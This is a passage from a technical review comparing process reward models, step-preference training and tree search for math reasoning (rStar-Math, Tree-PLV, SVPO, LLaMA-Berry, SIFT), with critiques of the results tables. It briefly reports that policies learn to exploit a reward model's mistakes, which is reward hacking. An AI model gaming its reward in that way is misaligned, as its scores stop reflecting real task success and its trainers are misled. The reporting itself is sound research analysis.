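The preference model beat the regression model on all seven tests, by an average of 1.7 points. The regression model beat the outcome model by an average of 9.3 points. So most of the improvement over best-of-n came with step-level scores and tree search, regardless of the loss used to train the scorer.

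Even that larger gap is hard to interpret, because the number of solutions doesn't measure the computation used. At test time, the search considers 32 candidates at every step and runs four rollouts per step. It generates an average of 5,453 tokens per MATH solution and 15,693 per AIME solution, so sixteen AIME solutions take about 250,000 tokens. An ordinary solution from the policy should be much shorter, since the policy was trained on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens. A fairer test would have let the outcome model choose from more solutions.

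The comparison between the two process models is better controlled. They used the same search and produced scores in the same range, so a difference in scale is less likely to explain the result than in the robot experiments of Ahn and colleagues. But the preference model's lead is small, at six problems out of 500 on MATH and one out of 30 on AIME. If the two models were equally good and the tests independent, the preference model would win all seven tests only once in 128 times. But the tests all use the same two trained models, so they are not independent, and one lucky training run could explain every win.

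The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The preference model was trained only on the best and worst siblings, with a further condition on where they led, while the regression model was trained on the Q-value of every step in its training solutions. In the algebra example, the preference model's training data would exclude B and D, whose Q-values are among the least reliable. Dropping such steps might have helped the regression model too. A clean test would be to train a regression model on A, C, E and F alone, or a pairwise model on every pair of siblings with different Q-values, but the paper reports neither.

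Some of the regression labels may also have been outside the model's output range. By the paper's formulas, a step with a starting score of 0.9 and one successful rollout has a Q-value of 1.9, but the regression model can't output more than 1. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the labels. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the ablation as evidence for pairwise training, but notes that experiments in other fields have given mixed results.

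### The results in early 2025

With 64 solutions per problem, rStar-Math raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%. This matched OpenAI's o1-mini and exceeded o1-preview, which scored 85.5%. rStar-Math solved 53.3% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 56.7% for o1-mini. These were excellent results for a 7-billion-parameter model in early 2025, although larger models trained by reinforcement learning soon surpassed them.

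Fine-tuning the policy on solutions from the search accounted for 19.6 points of the 31.2-point gain on MATH. Using the search with eight solutions added another 11 points, and increasing the number of solutions from eight to 64 added only 0.6. The search contributed more on AIME, raising accuracy from 26.7% for the policy alone to 50.0% with 16 solutions.

The preference model also worked with policies other than the one that had generated its training data. Using it, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 88.6% on MATH and a 3.8-billion-parameter one reached 86.4%, again with 64 solutions. However, the team had fine-tuned both on solutions from the original, larger policy. Guan and colleagues conclude that once a policy is reasonably strong, the scorer largely determines the final accuracy.

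The *rStar-Math* team said in a discussion on the paper's Hugging Face page that it had searched the training data for test problems and removed a few hundred possible matches with MATH and two olympiad collections.

### DeepSeek's negative report

In the same month, DeepSeek reported that process reward models and tree search had not been worthwhile in training its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relied on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. For mathematics, a program rewarded correct final answers, and no model judged the steps.

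They gave three reasons for abandoning process reward models. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model to correct them takes more computation. They found these models useful for choosing among finished answers or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

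Guo and colleagues tried a tree search cycle similar to rStar-Math's. A value model guided the search, and the solutions it found trained both the policy and the value model for the next attempt. Because text offers far more possible continuations than chess, they limited how far each node could expand, which could leave the search stuck in a local optimum. They also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough for the cycle to keep improving. Long reasoning adds to the difficulty, because the final result is hard to predict from a partial solution when the model often revises its earlier work.

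The two reports conflict less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues accept that tree search can improve answers when a trained value model is available, and rStar-Math's largest gains on AIME came from this kind of search. The reports differ on whether repeated search can keep improving a model, and here rStar-Math is a counterexample, since its policy improved in every round. But its conditions were easier, because each step is a block of code with a marked end and a solution has at most 16 steps. The preference model also never served as a reward in reinforcement learning, so the policy had less opportunity to learn to exploit it. DeepSeek did not report figures for its failed attempts or say whether it had tried training the value model on comparisons.

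Reinforcement learning and search can be roughly compared on the same base model, Qwen2-Math-7B. Guo and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning alone, and it solved 22.3% of AIME 2024. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned it on rStar-Math's solutions, and it solved 16.7% by itself and 43.3% with the preference model and 16 solutions per problem. Reinforcement learning thus produced the better policy for a single attempt, but search reached higher accuracy by using much more computation per problem.

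### What the rStar team did next

The group's next mathematics system, *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, August 2025), dropped both the preference model and the tree search. The team, which included Guan and several others from rStar-Math, used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model to reason at length and run Python code while reasoning. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

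Shang and colleagues decided against rewarding individual steps. They argue, much as DeepSeek did, that step rewards require a separate reward model and careful tuning, are open to exploitation by the policy, and can discourage exploration early in training. These arguments concern rewards in reinforcement learning, and their paper reports no experiment that tests the preference model as a source of such rewards.

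The new system still evaluates reasoning quality, but only when choosing training data. For each problem, the policy generates 32 solutions and the program keeps 16. Among the correct ones, it favours those with fewer coding errors and cleaner formatting. It samples the wrong ones at random so that the training data covers many kinds of mistake.

With a single attempt per problem, rStar2-Agent solved 97.8% of MATH and 80.6% of AIME 2024, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1's 97.3% and 79.8%. rStar2-Agent's AIME solutions averaged about 9,300 tokens. rStar-Math reached 53.3% on AIME with 64 solutions per problem, which would take about a million tokens per problem at its reported average. The newer system started from a larger and more recent base model, Qwen3-14B, so the change of method can't account for the whole difference. Even so, these results gave the group little reason to keep using the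 search.

The team released rStar-Math's code. A reader asked on the Hugging Face page whether the team would also release the trained models, but nobody replied. Without those models, reproducing the full system means repeating the four rounds, starting with the two weeks on 80 H100 processors.

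## Verifiers trained on ranked reasoning steps

rStar-Math compares alternative next steps from the same partial solution. Three designs from 2024 rank different sets of steps. Tree-PLV compares sibling steps and then the solutions that continue from them. The Process Q-value Model compares the steps of a single solution with one another, so it needs no siblings. Step-level Value Preference Optimization (SVPO) adds comparisons between branches and combines them with regression. All three improved on their baselines, but much of the evidence comes from best-of-n rather than from guided search.

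### Tree-PLV: sibling steps from a best-first search

He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, collect Tree-PLV's training data as follows:

1. The policy proposes several next steps from the current partial solution.
2. The policy completes the solution eight times from each of them. A step's reward is its soft label, the share of these rollouts that succeed.
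3. The program expands the step with the highest reward and repeats the process until the solution ends.
4. Two siblings form a preference pair if their rewards differ by at least 0.375, or three rollouts out of eight.

In the algebra example, steps A and B have rewards of 0.75 and 0.375, so they only just qualify as a pair.

The required difference removes many of the wrong labels. For siblings with true success rates of 0.70 and 0.40, about half of all comparisons meet it, and 99% of those have the right order, compared with 93% without the requirement. It helps less when the siblings' true rates are close. With rates of 0.55 and 0.50, a third of the remaining labels are still wrong. He et al. found that raising the required difference improved the verifier up to a point, but that 0.5 was too high. They suggest that a value of 0.5 left too few comparisons between similar steps.

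The program then turns each pair of steps into a pair of complete solutions. It attaches a successful rollout to the better step and a failed one to the worse step. The loss is

−Σ ln σ(r(x, y⁺₁…ᵢ) − r(x, y⁻₁…ᵢ))

where x is the problem, y⁺₁…ᵢ and y⁻₁…ᵢ are the first i steps of the two solutions, and r is the verifier's score. The sum runs from the step where the solutions diverge to the last step. The first term compares A with B. The next compares the step that followed A with the step that followed B, and so on.

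These later terms train the verifier to compare partial solutions with different histories, which sibling pairs alone do not do. But their labels are less reliable, because each depends on the outcome of one rollout per side. If the failed solution goes wrong only in its last line, the loss still trains the verifier to score all the sound steps after B below their counterparts.

### Comparison with binary labels

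He and colleagues made about 100,000 pairs from 6,000 GSM8K problems and used them to train a verifier based on Mistral-7B. They tested it with best-of-n selection from 64 solutions per problem. The table shows the results when the untuned Mistral-7B wrote the solutions. MATH500 is the usual test set of 500 MATH problems.

| Selection method | Training labels | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
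| Majority vote | None | 67.55% | 17.00% |
| Outcome reward model | Right or wrong, whole solution | 70.74% | 14.40% |
| Self-Explore | Pairs built around the first error | 72.18% | 20.00% |
| Math-Shepherd | Right or wrong, each step | 74.91% | 21.20% |
| Tree-PLV | Pairs of siblings and their continuations | 82.79% | 26.80% |

Tree-PLV's gains of 15.2 and 9.8 points over majority vote (self-consistency) show the value of a good verifier. Its gains of 7.9 and 5.6 points over Math-Shepherd are more relevant to the choice of labels. The MATH500 result also tests generalisation, since the preference pairs came only from the easier GSM8K problems.

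Self-Explore shows that comparisons alone are not enough. Its verifier was also trained on pairs, but it did worse than Math-Shepherd on both tests and trailed Tree-PLV by 10.6 points on GSM8K. How the pairs were made evidently mattered at least as much as the use of pairs. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained verifiers on complete solutions using either preferences or binary labels. Preferences gave better results than binary labels, and preferences between steps gave better results than preferences between complete solutions.

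Tree-PLV's advantage over Math-Shepherd shrank with stronger policies. It was 0.6 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH500 when a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics generated the solutions, and 1.0 and 0.4 points with WizardMath-7B. The 0.4-point gain on MATH500 is only two problems.

He et al. also say that Tree-PLV needs only 22.7% as much training data as Math-Shepherd. This figure matches the ratio of Tree-PLV's 100,000 pairs to Math-Shepherd's roughly 440,000 labelled solutions. However, each pair contains two solutions, and the figure doesn't count the rollouts needed to make the labels, so it doesn't measure how much compute is needed.

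These results don't show that Tree-PLV can guide a search. The best-first search that produced its training data used rollouts checked against known answers, not the verifier's scores. He et al. list guidance during reasoning as future work.

### The Process Q-value Model: an order within one solution

In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) derive a ranking from the order in which steps occur. They object that cross-entropy training treats each step in isolation, although the chances of success at successive steps are related.

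The assumption is that after a correct partial solution, an ideal policy's next step is much more likely to be correct than wrong, and that the policy is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one.

Let p be the chance of success from a correct partial solution at some later step, and q the chance from a wrong one, with p greater than q. Suppose an earlier step is correct, and the policy has a chance e of going wrong before the later step. The chance of success from the earlier step is then

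(1 − e)p + eq = p − e(p − q)

This is less than p, so values rise along a series of correct steps. Each correct step removes one opportunity to make a mistake. Now suppose the earlier step is wrong, and the policy has a chance c of correcting itself before the later step. The chance of success is

cp + (1 − c)q = q + c(p − q)

This is more than q, so values fall along a series of wrong steps, as the opportunities to recover run out.

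The same calculation gives the gap between correct and wrong steps. If p is 0.8, q is 0.1 and the first step is correct 90% of the time, the chance of success at the start is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A correct first step raises it by 0.07, while a wrong one lowers it by 0.63. Li and Li therefore arrive at this order:

last wrong step < … < first wrong step ≪ start < first correct step < … < last correct step

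The derivation uses a single p for all correct partial solutions at the same point, but p varies among real ones. Step B in the algebra example is correct, yet taking it lowers the policy's success rate from about 0.56 to 0.375. An order based on correctness would still place B above the start, which is a serious limitation for guiding an ordinary policy.

### The loss and its margin

Let C be the set of correct steps, numbered in order from 1, and W the set of wrong steps. Q is the model's score, which has no fixed range. The loss is

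−(1/|C|) · Σₜ ln [ exp(Qₜ) / (Σₛ≤ₜ exp(Qₛ) + Σ_w exp(Q_w + ζ)) ]

where t runs from 0 to the number of correct steps, s from 0 to t, and w over the wrong steps. Q₀ is the score of the starting point, which Li and Li set to 0. Each term requires one correct step to outscore the start, the earlier correct steps and all the wrong steps. The margin ζ is added to every wrong step's score, so a correct step must win by more. With only two items and no margin, a term is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

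Suppose a solution has one correct step with a score of 1 and one wrong step with a score of −3. The loss is 0.38 with no margin and 2.18 with a margin of 4. The steps are already in the right order, but the margin continues to push their scores apart.

Fixing the start at 0 also gives the scores a reference point, so adding 5 to every step's score would change this loss, though not the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. But easy and hard problems all start at 0, which the logistic function converts to a 50% chance of success. The scores therefore can't be read as probabilities of success across problems of different difficulty.

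The order derived above also ranks the wrong steps against each other, but the loss ignores this part of the ranking. Every step after the first error is labeled wrong in the training data without being checked, so the order of the wrong steps is unreliable.

### Results on MATH500

Li and Li trained on the existing Math-Shepherd data and compared their loss with cross-entropy, using the same labels and 7-billion-parameter base model for both. This isolates the effect of the loss better than the Tree-PLV comparison does. The main test was best-of-n with up to 128 solutions from each of three policies, where each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step.

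The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with 128 solutions. The rows for margins of 0 and 16 come from a separate experiment that left out longer solutions, about 11% of the training data.

| Training loss | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, one solution | 24.4% | 18.4% | 37.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 42.0% | 37.0% | 39.8% |
| Ranking, margin 0 | 36.4% | 28.0% | 46.6% |
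| Ranking, margin 2 | 41.2% | 35.0% | 51.4% |
| Ranking, margin 4 | 44.6% | 39.0% | 47.8% |
| Ranking, margin 16 | 39.2% | 35.0% | 39.0% |

The gain that Li and Li emphasise, from 39.8% to 51.4% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, is the largest in the table and depends on an unusually weak baseline. That baseline, cross-entropy, was only 2.4 points better than taking a single solution. It reached 43.6% when choosing among eight solutions and got worse with more. With eight solutions, the ranking loss gained 4.0 points over cross-entropy. For the other two policies, the gains with 128 solutions were 2.6 and 2.0 points at a margin of 4. At a margin of 2, the ranking loss did worse than cross-entropy for both.

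Without a margin, the ranking loss performed much worse than cross-entropy for two of the three policies. The model therefore needed to learn both the order of the steps and that the gap between correct and wrong steps is large. An ordinary preference pair doesn't include the size of the gap. At a margin of 4, also ranking the wrong steps against each other lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 4.4 points, which supports the decision to leave those comparisons out.

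According to the paper, the ranking loss also needs less data. With three-quarters of the data, it beat cross-entropy by 4.4 to 7.2 points. With half the data, models trained with either loss did worse than picking a solution at random, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on small datasets.

In one smaller experiment, Li and Li used the models to guide a beam search that kept eight partial solutions, again on MATH500. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy, accuracy was 31.6% with the ranking loss, 26.4% with cross-entropy, and 17.2% with a single attempt and no search. With Eurus-7B, the corresponding figures were 29.2%, 24.2%, and 19.4%. The ranking loss's gains of about five points over cross-entropy are more relevant to tree search than the headline result, because the loss was the only planned difference and the scores determined which partial solutions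 to keep.

### Solutions that recover from an error

Li and Li checked their assumption using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of an ideal policy. They took 256 solutions with more than six steps, half of them correct, and sampled 32 rollouts from each partial solution. Success rates were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones. The rates rose as correct steps accumulated and mostly fell as wrong ones did.

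This check used a smaller model to test whether each next step was correct, but that model could correct an error in its own rollouts and so hide it. To limit this, the researchers used only data from after the fifth step. However, a policy has more opportunity to recover from an early error than from a late one, so the check omits the steps where the assumption is most doubtful.

Suppose a solution to the algebra problem has these five steps:

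1. It sets up x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
2. It cross-multiplies wrongly to get 2x = 5(3x − 7), so x = 35/13.
3. It substitutes this value into the fraction and gets 5/2 instead of 2/5.
4. It returns to the equation and cross-multiplies correctly to get 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. It finds the answer, 14.

The chance of success falls at step 2 and rises again by step 4. The theorem allows for this, since its proof includes the chance c of recovery and step 4 restores a correct partial solution, but the training labels cannot represent both the fall and the recovery. If any of the eight rollouts from step 2 recovers, the hard label marks step 2 as correct, and the loss ranks it above step 1. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* identifies such false positives as a main source of noise in Monte Carlo labels. If none of the eight recovers, every step from 2 onwards counts as wrong,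 and the loss pushes steps 4 and 5 far below the start. A search using these scores could abandon a branch just after it had recovered.

The gap is also smaller when the policy often recovers from errors. If the chance of success after a wrong first step were 0.6 instead of 0.1, the value at the start would be 0.78 and the error would lower it by only 0.18. A fixed margin of 4 would then exaggerate the error's effect. This matters more for recent reasoning models, which often revise their earlier work, than for the policies in these experiments.

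### SVPO: comparisons and regression together

*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao et al., 2024) trains a policy and a value model from the same search trees. The value model is a single extra output layer on the policy, so the two share almost all their parameters. Its scores range from −1 to 1.

They ran Monte Carlo tree search on 15,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, with up to 60 simulations per tree and ten trees per question. A correct final answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as −1. At each level of a tree, the program takes the step with the highest Q-value among those that led to a correct answer. It prefers this step to up to four others that did not:

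- two siblings
- one cousin, which is a step at the same depth with a different history
- one finished wrong solution of a different length

The value model has two losses. For a preferred partial solution u and a rejected one v, the comparison loss is

max(0, γ − (V(u) − V(v)))

where V is the model's score and γ is a margin of 0.5. If the scores are 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is 0.2, and it is zero once the gap reaches 0.5. The regression loss is the squared difference between V and the Q-value from the search, or the final result if the solution is complete. Chen and colleagues give the two losses equal weight.

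The policy learns from the same pairs through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred step more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a fixed copy of the original policy. Another term in the loss keeps the policy's preferences close to the value model's.

At test time, the value model guides a beam search. The policy proposes five next steps from each partial solution, and the program keeps the best one or three overall. The table compares the value losses, with averages over GSM8K, MATH and two harder problem sets.

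| Value loss | MATH, one kept | MATH, three kept | Average, one kept | Average, three kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison and regression | 64.4% | 67.2% | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| Regression only | 62.5% | 63.7% | 58.1% | 59.7% |
| Comparison only | 60.5% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 53.3% |

Training with both losses gave the best results. Regression alone did better than comparison alone, especially in the wider search, which kept three partial solutions instead of one. Widening the search helped the models trained with regression but lowered the comparison-only model's average by 3.6 points.

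Chen and colleagues suggest that this model lost the ability to rank cousins, which are steps from different branches. A search that keeps one partial solution compares only siblings, while a search that keeps three also compares cousins. This explanation is plausible, although the training pairs did include some cousins. Another possible reason is that every pair sets a successful step against an unsuccessful one. The model therefore never learns which of two successful steps is better, a choice that a wider search often has to make. One weakness of the experiment is that the value model and policy share parameters, so removing a value loss may change the policy too. The paper doesn't report how the policy performed alone in these runs.

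The full system's search results are strong for its size and date. The 7-billion-parameter policy solved 59.5% of the MATH test set without search, 64.4% when the search kept one partial solution and 67.2% when it kept three. With one partial solution kept, the system beat AlphaMath, an earlier system by the same researchers, by an average of 5.3 points over the four tests. But SVPO's policy was already 7.2 points ahead without search, so search added more to AlphaMath's accuracy, and the comparison doesn't show that SVPO has the better value model.

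### Using the pairs to train only the policy

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) also pairs the steps with the highest and lowest Q-values from a tree search, but it trains no separate value model. It uses DPO to update the policy, then repeats the search with the new policy. It gives less weight to a pair when the search visited the two steps about equally often. If the search visited the preferred step 30 times and the rejected one 10 times, the loss treats the label as having a 25% chance of being wrong.

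This training raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B from 75.9% to 80.7% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 32.2% on MATH. When the search also had access to reference solutions, accuracy was 81.8% on GSM8K and 34.7% on MATH. The policy answered these problems without best-of-n or tree search, so the results show that the pairs contain useful information, but not that a model trained on them can guide a search.

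In later work on training policies, *SPPD* (2025) keeps step preferences but varies the required margin according to the estimated values. *Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) replaces preferences with regression on step values and reports gains of 4% to 6% over existing methods that train on a fixed set of preferences.

### What step-level models respond to

A verifier can improve a search without judging reasoning the way its designers expect. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* by removing parts of the input. They split each step into a verbal description of what to do next and the mathematical expression that carries it out. In the algebra example, the description might be "cross-multiply" and the expression 5x = 2(3x − 7).

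They made preference pairs from Monte Carlo tree search, keeping only those whose values differed by more than 0.7, and trained a separate model for each kind of input. Each model then guided a greedy search, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct proposed five candidates per step and the program kept the highest-scoring one. These are the results for models built on DeepSeekMath-7B:

| Input to the model | GSM8K | MATH |
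|---|---|---|
| No model, single attempt | 78.47% | 31.16% |
| All descriptions and expressions | 86.20% | 38.58% |
| Expressions only | 85.82% | 39.64% |
| Latest expression only | 82.11% | 37.46% |
| Everything so far and the next description | 79.38% | 30.98% |

Removing the descriptions made no significant difference over 20 runs. The latest expression alone gave about half of the full-input gain on GSM8K and 85% on MATH. The earlier expressions accounted for most of the rest, which suggests that the models also check whether a new expression follows from previous ones.

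The model that judged a description before the calculation was almost useless on both tests. Scoring plans before the policy carries them out may therefore not save computation in a search. The result comes from small models and two mathematics datasets, and descriptions may matter more in subjects with fewer equations.

Ma and colleagues also found that the search tended to favour shorter solutions, although the preference data did not reward length directly. They suspect that the tree search used to generate the data did too little exploitation, returning too rarely to the branches that had done best so far. The tendency may also arise partly because each additional step gives the policy another chance to make a mistake, which can justify higher Q-values for shorter solutions.

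The expressions-only model also raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH from 48.48% to 54.12%, although its training pairs came from the 8-billion-parameter model. All these results come from guided search, so they are better evidence than Tree-PLV's best-of-n scores that a verifier trained on comparisons can guide search. But the study did not train a pointwise model on the same data, so it doesn't show whether the comparisons were necessary.

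### Later tests and higher accuracy

Other researchers have reused the Process Q-value Model's loss, with mixed results. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) adopts it as one of three training options, alongside cross-entropy and squared error. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares it with cross-entropy on the same Monte Carlo labels. The ranking loss raised the score on ProcessBench from 27.7 to 37.9 and on PRMBench, another test of step-level judgement, from 38.8 to 45.4. But it slightly lowered the score on MATH500, from 45.4 to 44.0, so better error detection again did not lead to more correct answers.

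*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) criticizes the model more directly, arguing that its scores have no consistent meaning across different solutions. The paper reports that the model did worse than the paper's own method in both best-of-n and beam search. The criticism is partly right, because the loss never compares steps from two different solutions and so doesn't determine which of two correct partial solutions should score higher. But the loss does give all solutions a common starting score of 0, and best-of-n and beam search compare only solutions to the same problem. The comparison-only version of SVPO had a similar gap in its training. The criticism doesn't overturn the improvement over cross-entropy that Li and Li found in beam search, because the paper compares the model with a different method.

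Newer systems have far exceeded the best MATH accuracy in these papers, SVPO's 67.2%. rStar-Math reached 90.0% in January 2025, and rStar2-Agent reached 97.8% in August 2025 with a single attempt per problem. The gains that verifiers brought in 2024 may not carry over to such strong policies. Tree-PLV's lead over Math-Shepherd on GSM8K fell from 7.9 points to 1.0 with a policy whose majority vote was right 89% of the time.

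## Comparing whole solutions and whole agents during the search

The value models in the previous sections learn from comparisons but score each partial solution separately, so the search never compares two candidates directly. Other systems make comparisons during the search. They still need a value for each node to decide which to expand, so they have to combine the results of many pairwise comparisons into a score. *LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for nodes that are complete solutions to a mathematics problem, and *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) does it for nodes that are versions of a coding agent.

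### Solutions as nodes and rewrites as edges

LLaMA-Berry's policy is LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers did not train further. The search starts from one complete solution and repeats four phases:

1. Selection. The program picks a solution using UCT with an exploration constant of 1.4. It passes over a solution that already has two rewrites if at least one of them has a higher value.
2. Expansion. The policy writes a critique of the solution, then a new solution that takes the critique into account.
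3. Evaluation. A reward model compares the new solution with others in the tree, and the program turns the verdicts into a value between 0 and 1.
4. Backup. The parent's value moves a tenth of the way towards the new solution's value. A parent at 0.40 with a new rewrite at 0.90 rises to 0.45.

In the algebra problem, the policy might start with a solution that cross-multiplies wrongly and gets 35/13. The critique points out the mistake, and the rewrite gets 14. The paper calls each iteration a rollout, although every node is a finished solution and the program never samples a continuation.

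### A reward model that reads both solutions

The reward model is a 2-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 2. It is given a problem and two solutions and asked whether the first solution is better. The probability it assigns to "Yes" serves as the chance that it is. The paper writes this chance as a Bradley-Terry formula, but the model never scores either solution separately. Robometer's joint model for robot videos has the same form, and it ranked unfamiliar videos better than separate scores did.

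The training pairs come from two existing collections. The first contains human step labels by Lightman and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues assemble the labelled steps into complete solutions and prefer the one whose last step has the better label, or the one with better steps overall if those labels are equal. The second, OpenMathInstruct-1, contains solutions with right and wrong final answers, and they prefer the right ones. They have about 7.8 million training examples after removing possible overlaps with the test sets. They use DPO to make the correct reply, "Yes" or "No", more likely than the other.

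These labels measure the quality of a solution as it stands, so they work well for choosing the final answer. They work less well for the selection phase, where a solution is worth expanding if its rewrites are likely to be better. A wrong solution with one obvious slip may be a better starting point than a correct solution, which rewriting cannot improve.

### From verdicts to one value per solution

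The method for combining the verdicts, an enhanced Borda count, has five steps:

1. Solution i beats solution j if the reward model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that i is better.
2. The program fills in missing comparisons by transitivity. If i beats k and k beats j, it counts i as beating j, and it repeats this until it can add nothing more.
3. It counts how many solutions each one beats, directly or by inference.
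4. It breaks ties by asking the reward model about the tied solutions in both orders. Solution i goes ahead if the model favours "i is better than j" more strongly than "j is better than i".
5. It converts each rank into a global value, 1 − (rank − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of solutions.

The node's value is then 0.9 times the global value plus 0.1 times a local value based on comparisons between the solution and its own rewrites. The paper calls the local value a win rate, but the printed formula counts the rewrites that beat the solution. With a global value of 0.67 and a local value of 0.5, a node's value is about 0.65.

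Suppose the tree has four solutions to the algebra problem. Solution 1 cross-multiplies and gets 14, solution 2 tries whole numbers and gets 14, solution 3 cross-multiplies wrongly and gets 35/13, and solution 4 guesses that the answer is 2. The reward model has compared only three pairs, preferring solution 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4. The last column shows what happens if it then compares 1 with 3 and wrongly prefers 3.

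| Solution | Beats directly | Beats by inference | Total | Global value | Total if 3 also beats 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | none | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 4 | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the wrong verdict, three comparisons are enough to rank all four solutions. The wrong verdict creates a cycle in which solution 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. By transitivity, each of these three then beats the other two, so they tie. If the wrong verdict had been that 4 beats 1, all four would have tied.

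Zhang and colleagues say that the tie-break keeps the ranking consistent even when there are cycles. The tie-break works for two tied solutions but not for a cycle of three, because the direct verdicts formed the cycle. The order then depends on which pair the sorting program checks first, and the solution that got 35/13 could rank first with a global value of 1.

Using the probabilities themselves would often help. Suppose the model gives solution 1 a 90% chance of beating solution 2, solution 2 an 80% chance of beating solution 3, and solution 3 only a 55% chance of beating solution 1, and that reversing the order of a pair gives the complementary probability. Adding up each solution's chances against the other two gives 1.35 for solution 1, 0.90 for solution 2 and 0.75 for solution 3, so solution 1 ranks first.

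The paper also proves that the global values converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes many independent comparisons of every pair, each more likely to be right than wrong. If the judge is right 60% of the time on the closest pairs, the paper's bound shows that 424 comparisons per pair are enough to rank 16 solutions correctly with 95% confidence. The search can't get independent comparisons by asking the same reward model the same question again, because the model returns the same probability each time.

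### Accuracy by number of rollouts

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | College Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 76.6% | 47.2% | 33.8% | 15.4% |
| Majority vote over 8 | 89.8% | 54.8% | 36.4% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA-Berry, 8 rollouts | 94.9% | 69.4% | 63.7% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA-Berry, 16 rollouts | 96.1% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 55.1% |

On AIME 2024, the policy alone solved 2 of the 30 problems, and the search solved 5 with 8 rollouts and 8 with 16.

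It is unclear what the search figures measure, because one version of the paper defines them as the accuracy of the reward model's top choice among k solutions and another as pass@k over the ranked solutions. Pass@k normally counts a problem as solved if any of the k solutions is right, so the final ranking would not affect the score. The College Math result makes the pass@k reading plausible, since rStar-Math reached only 59.0% there with eight solutions and a much stronger policy.

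The ablation replaces the reward model with scores that the policy gives to its own solutions. With 16 rollouts, this lowered the share of problems solved from 76.6% to 36.4% on MATH500 and from 96.1% to 81.4% on GSM8K. A single attempt solved 46.2% of MATH500, so searching with a poor scorer can be worse than not searching. But the experiment changes two things at once, because the reward model compares solutions and has learned from millions of labelled examples, while the policy scores them individually and has no such training. A fair test of comparison would train the same Gemma model on the same two collections to score single solutions.

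### Agents as nodes

A coding agent is a language model together with a program that gives it instructions and tools, such as commands to edit files and run tests. In Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search, or SIFT, each node is a version of that program. The language model that does the coding stays the same throughout a search.

Finding out how good a new version is takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to attempt many programming tasks. Fu and colleagues therefore add a cheaper signal from a judge, which is a general language model with no special training for the role. Each new agent goes through these stages:

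1. A language model reads the parent agent's code and records of its failures, then writes a change to the code.
2. The new agent attempts a few easy tasks, and the program discards it if it fails them.
3. The judge compares its code with that of up to ten of the best agents so far, one at a time. The judge never sees the tasks or the results.
4. The program recalculates a strength for every agent in the tree.
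5. The agent joins a queue for evaluation on 50 tasks, ordered by its rank. It can become a parent before the evaluation finishes, using its own parent's accuracy in the meantime.

### Fitting the strengths and choosing a parent

The strengths come from the original Bradley-Terry model, in which agent i beats agent j with probability θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ). This is the logistic function of the difference between their scores if each score is ln θ. Let Wᵢⱼ be the number of times the judge has preferred i to j. The program chooses the strengths that maximise the sum over all ordered pairs of

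(Wᵢⱼ + λ) · ln [θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)]

where λ is a small positive constant that adds imaginary wins in both directions. Without it, an agent that had won every comparison would have an infinite strength. With only two agents, one verdict and λ = 1, the winner is twice as strong as the loser. To find the maximum, the program repeatedly replaces each strength with

Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼ + λ) / Σⱼ [(Wᵢⱼ + Wⱼᵢ + 2λ) / (θᵢ + θⱼ)]

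and rescales them all so that they average 1.

With λ = 1, this method uses the four verdicts in the algebra example, including the wrong one, to give solutions 1 to 4 strengths of 1.01, 1.01, 1.17 and 0.81. The cycle no longer makes the order arbitrary, but solution 3 still comes first because it is the only one with a win over the weak solution 4. If the judge also compared solutions 1 and 2 with solution 4 and preferred them, the first three would tie.

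The search uses only the order of the strengths. It picks agent i as the next parent with probability proportional to

exp(−r_b − r_a) / (1 + v)

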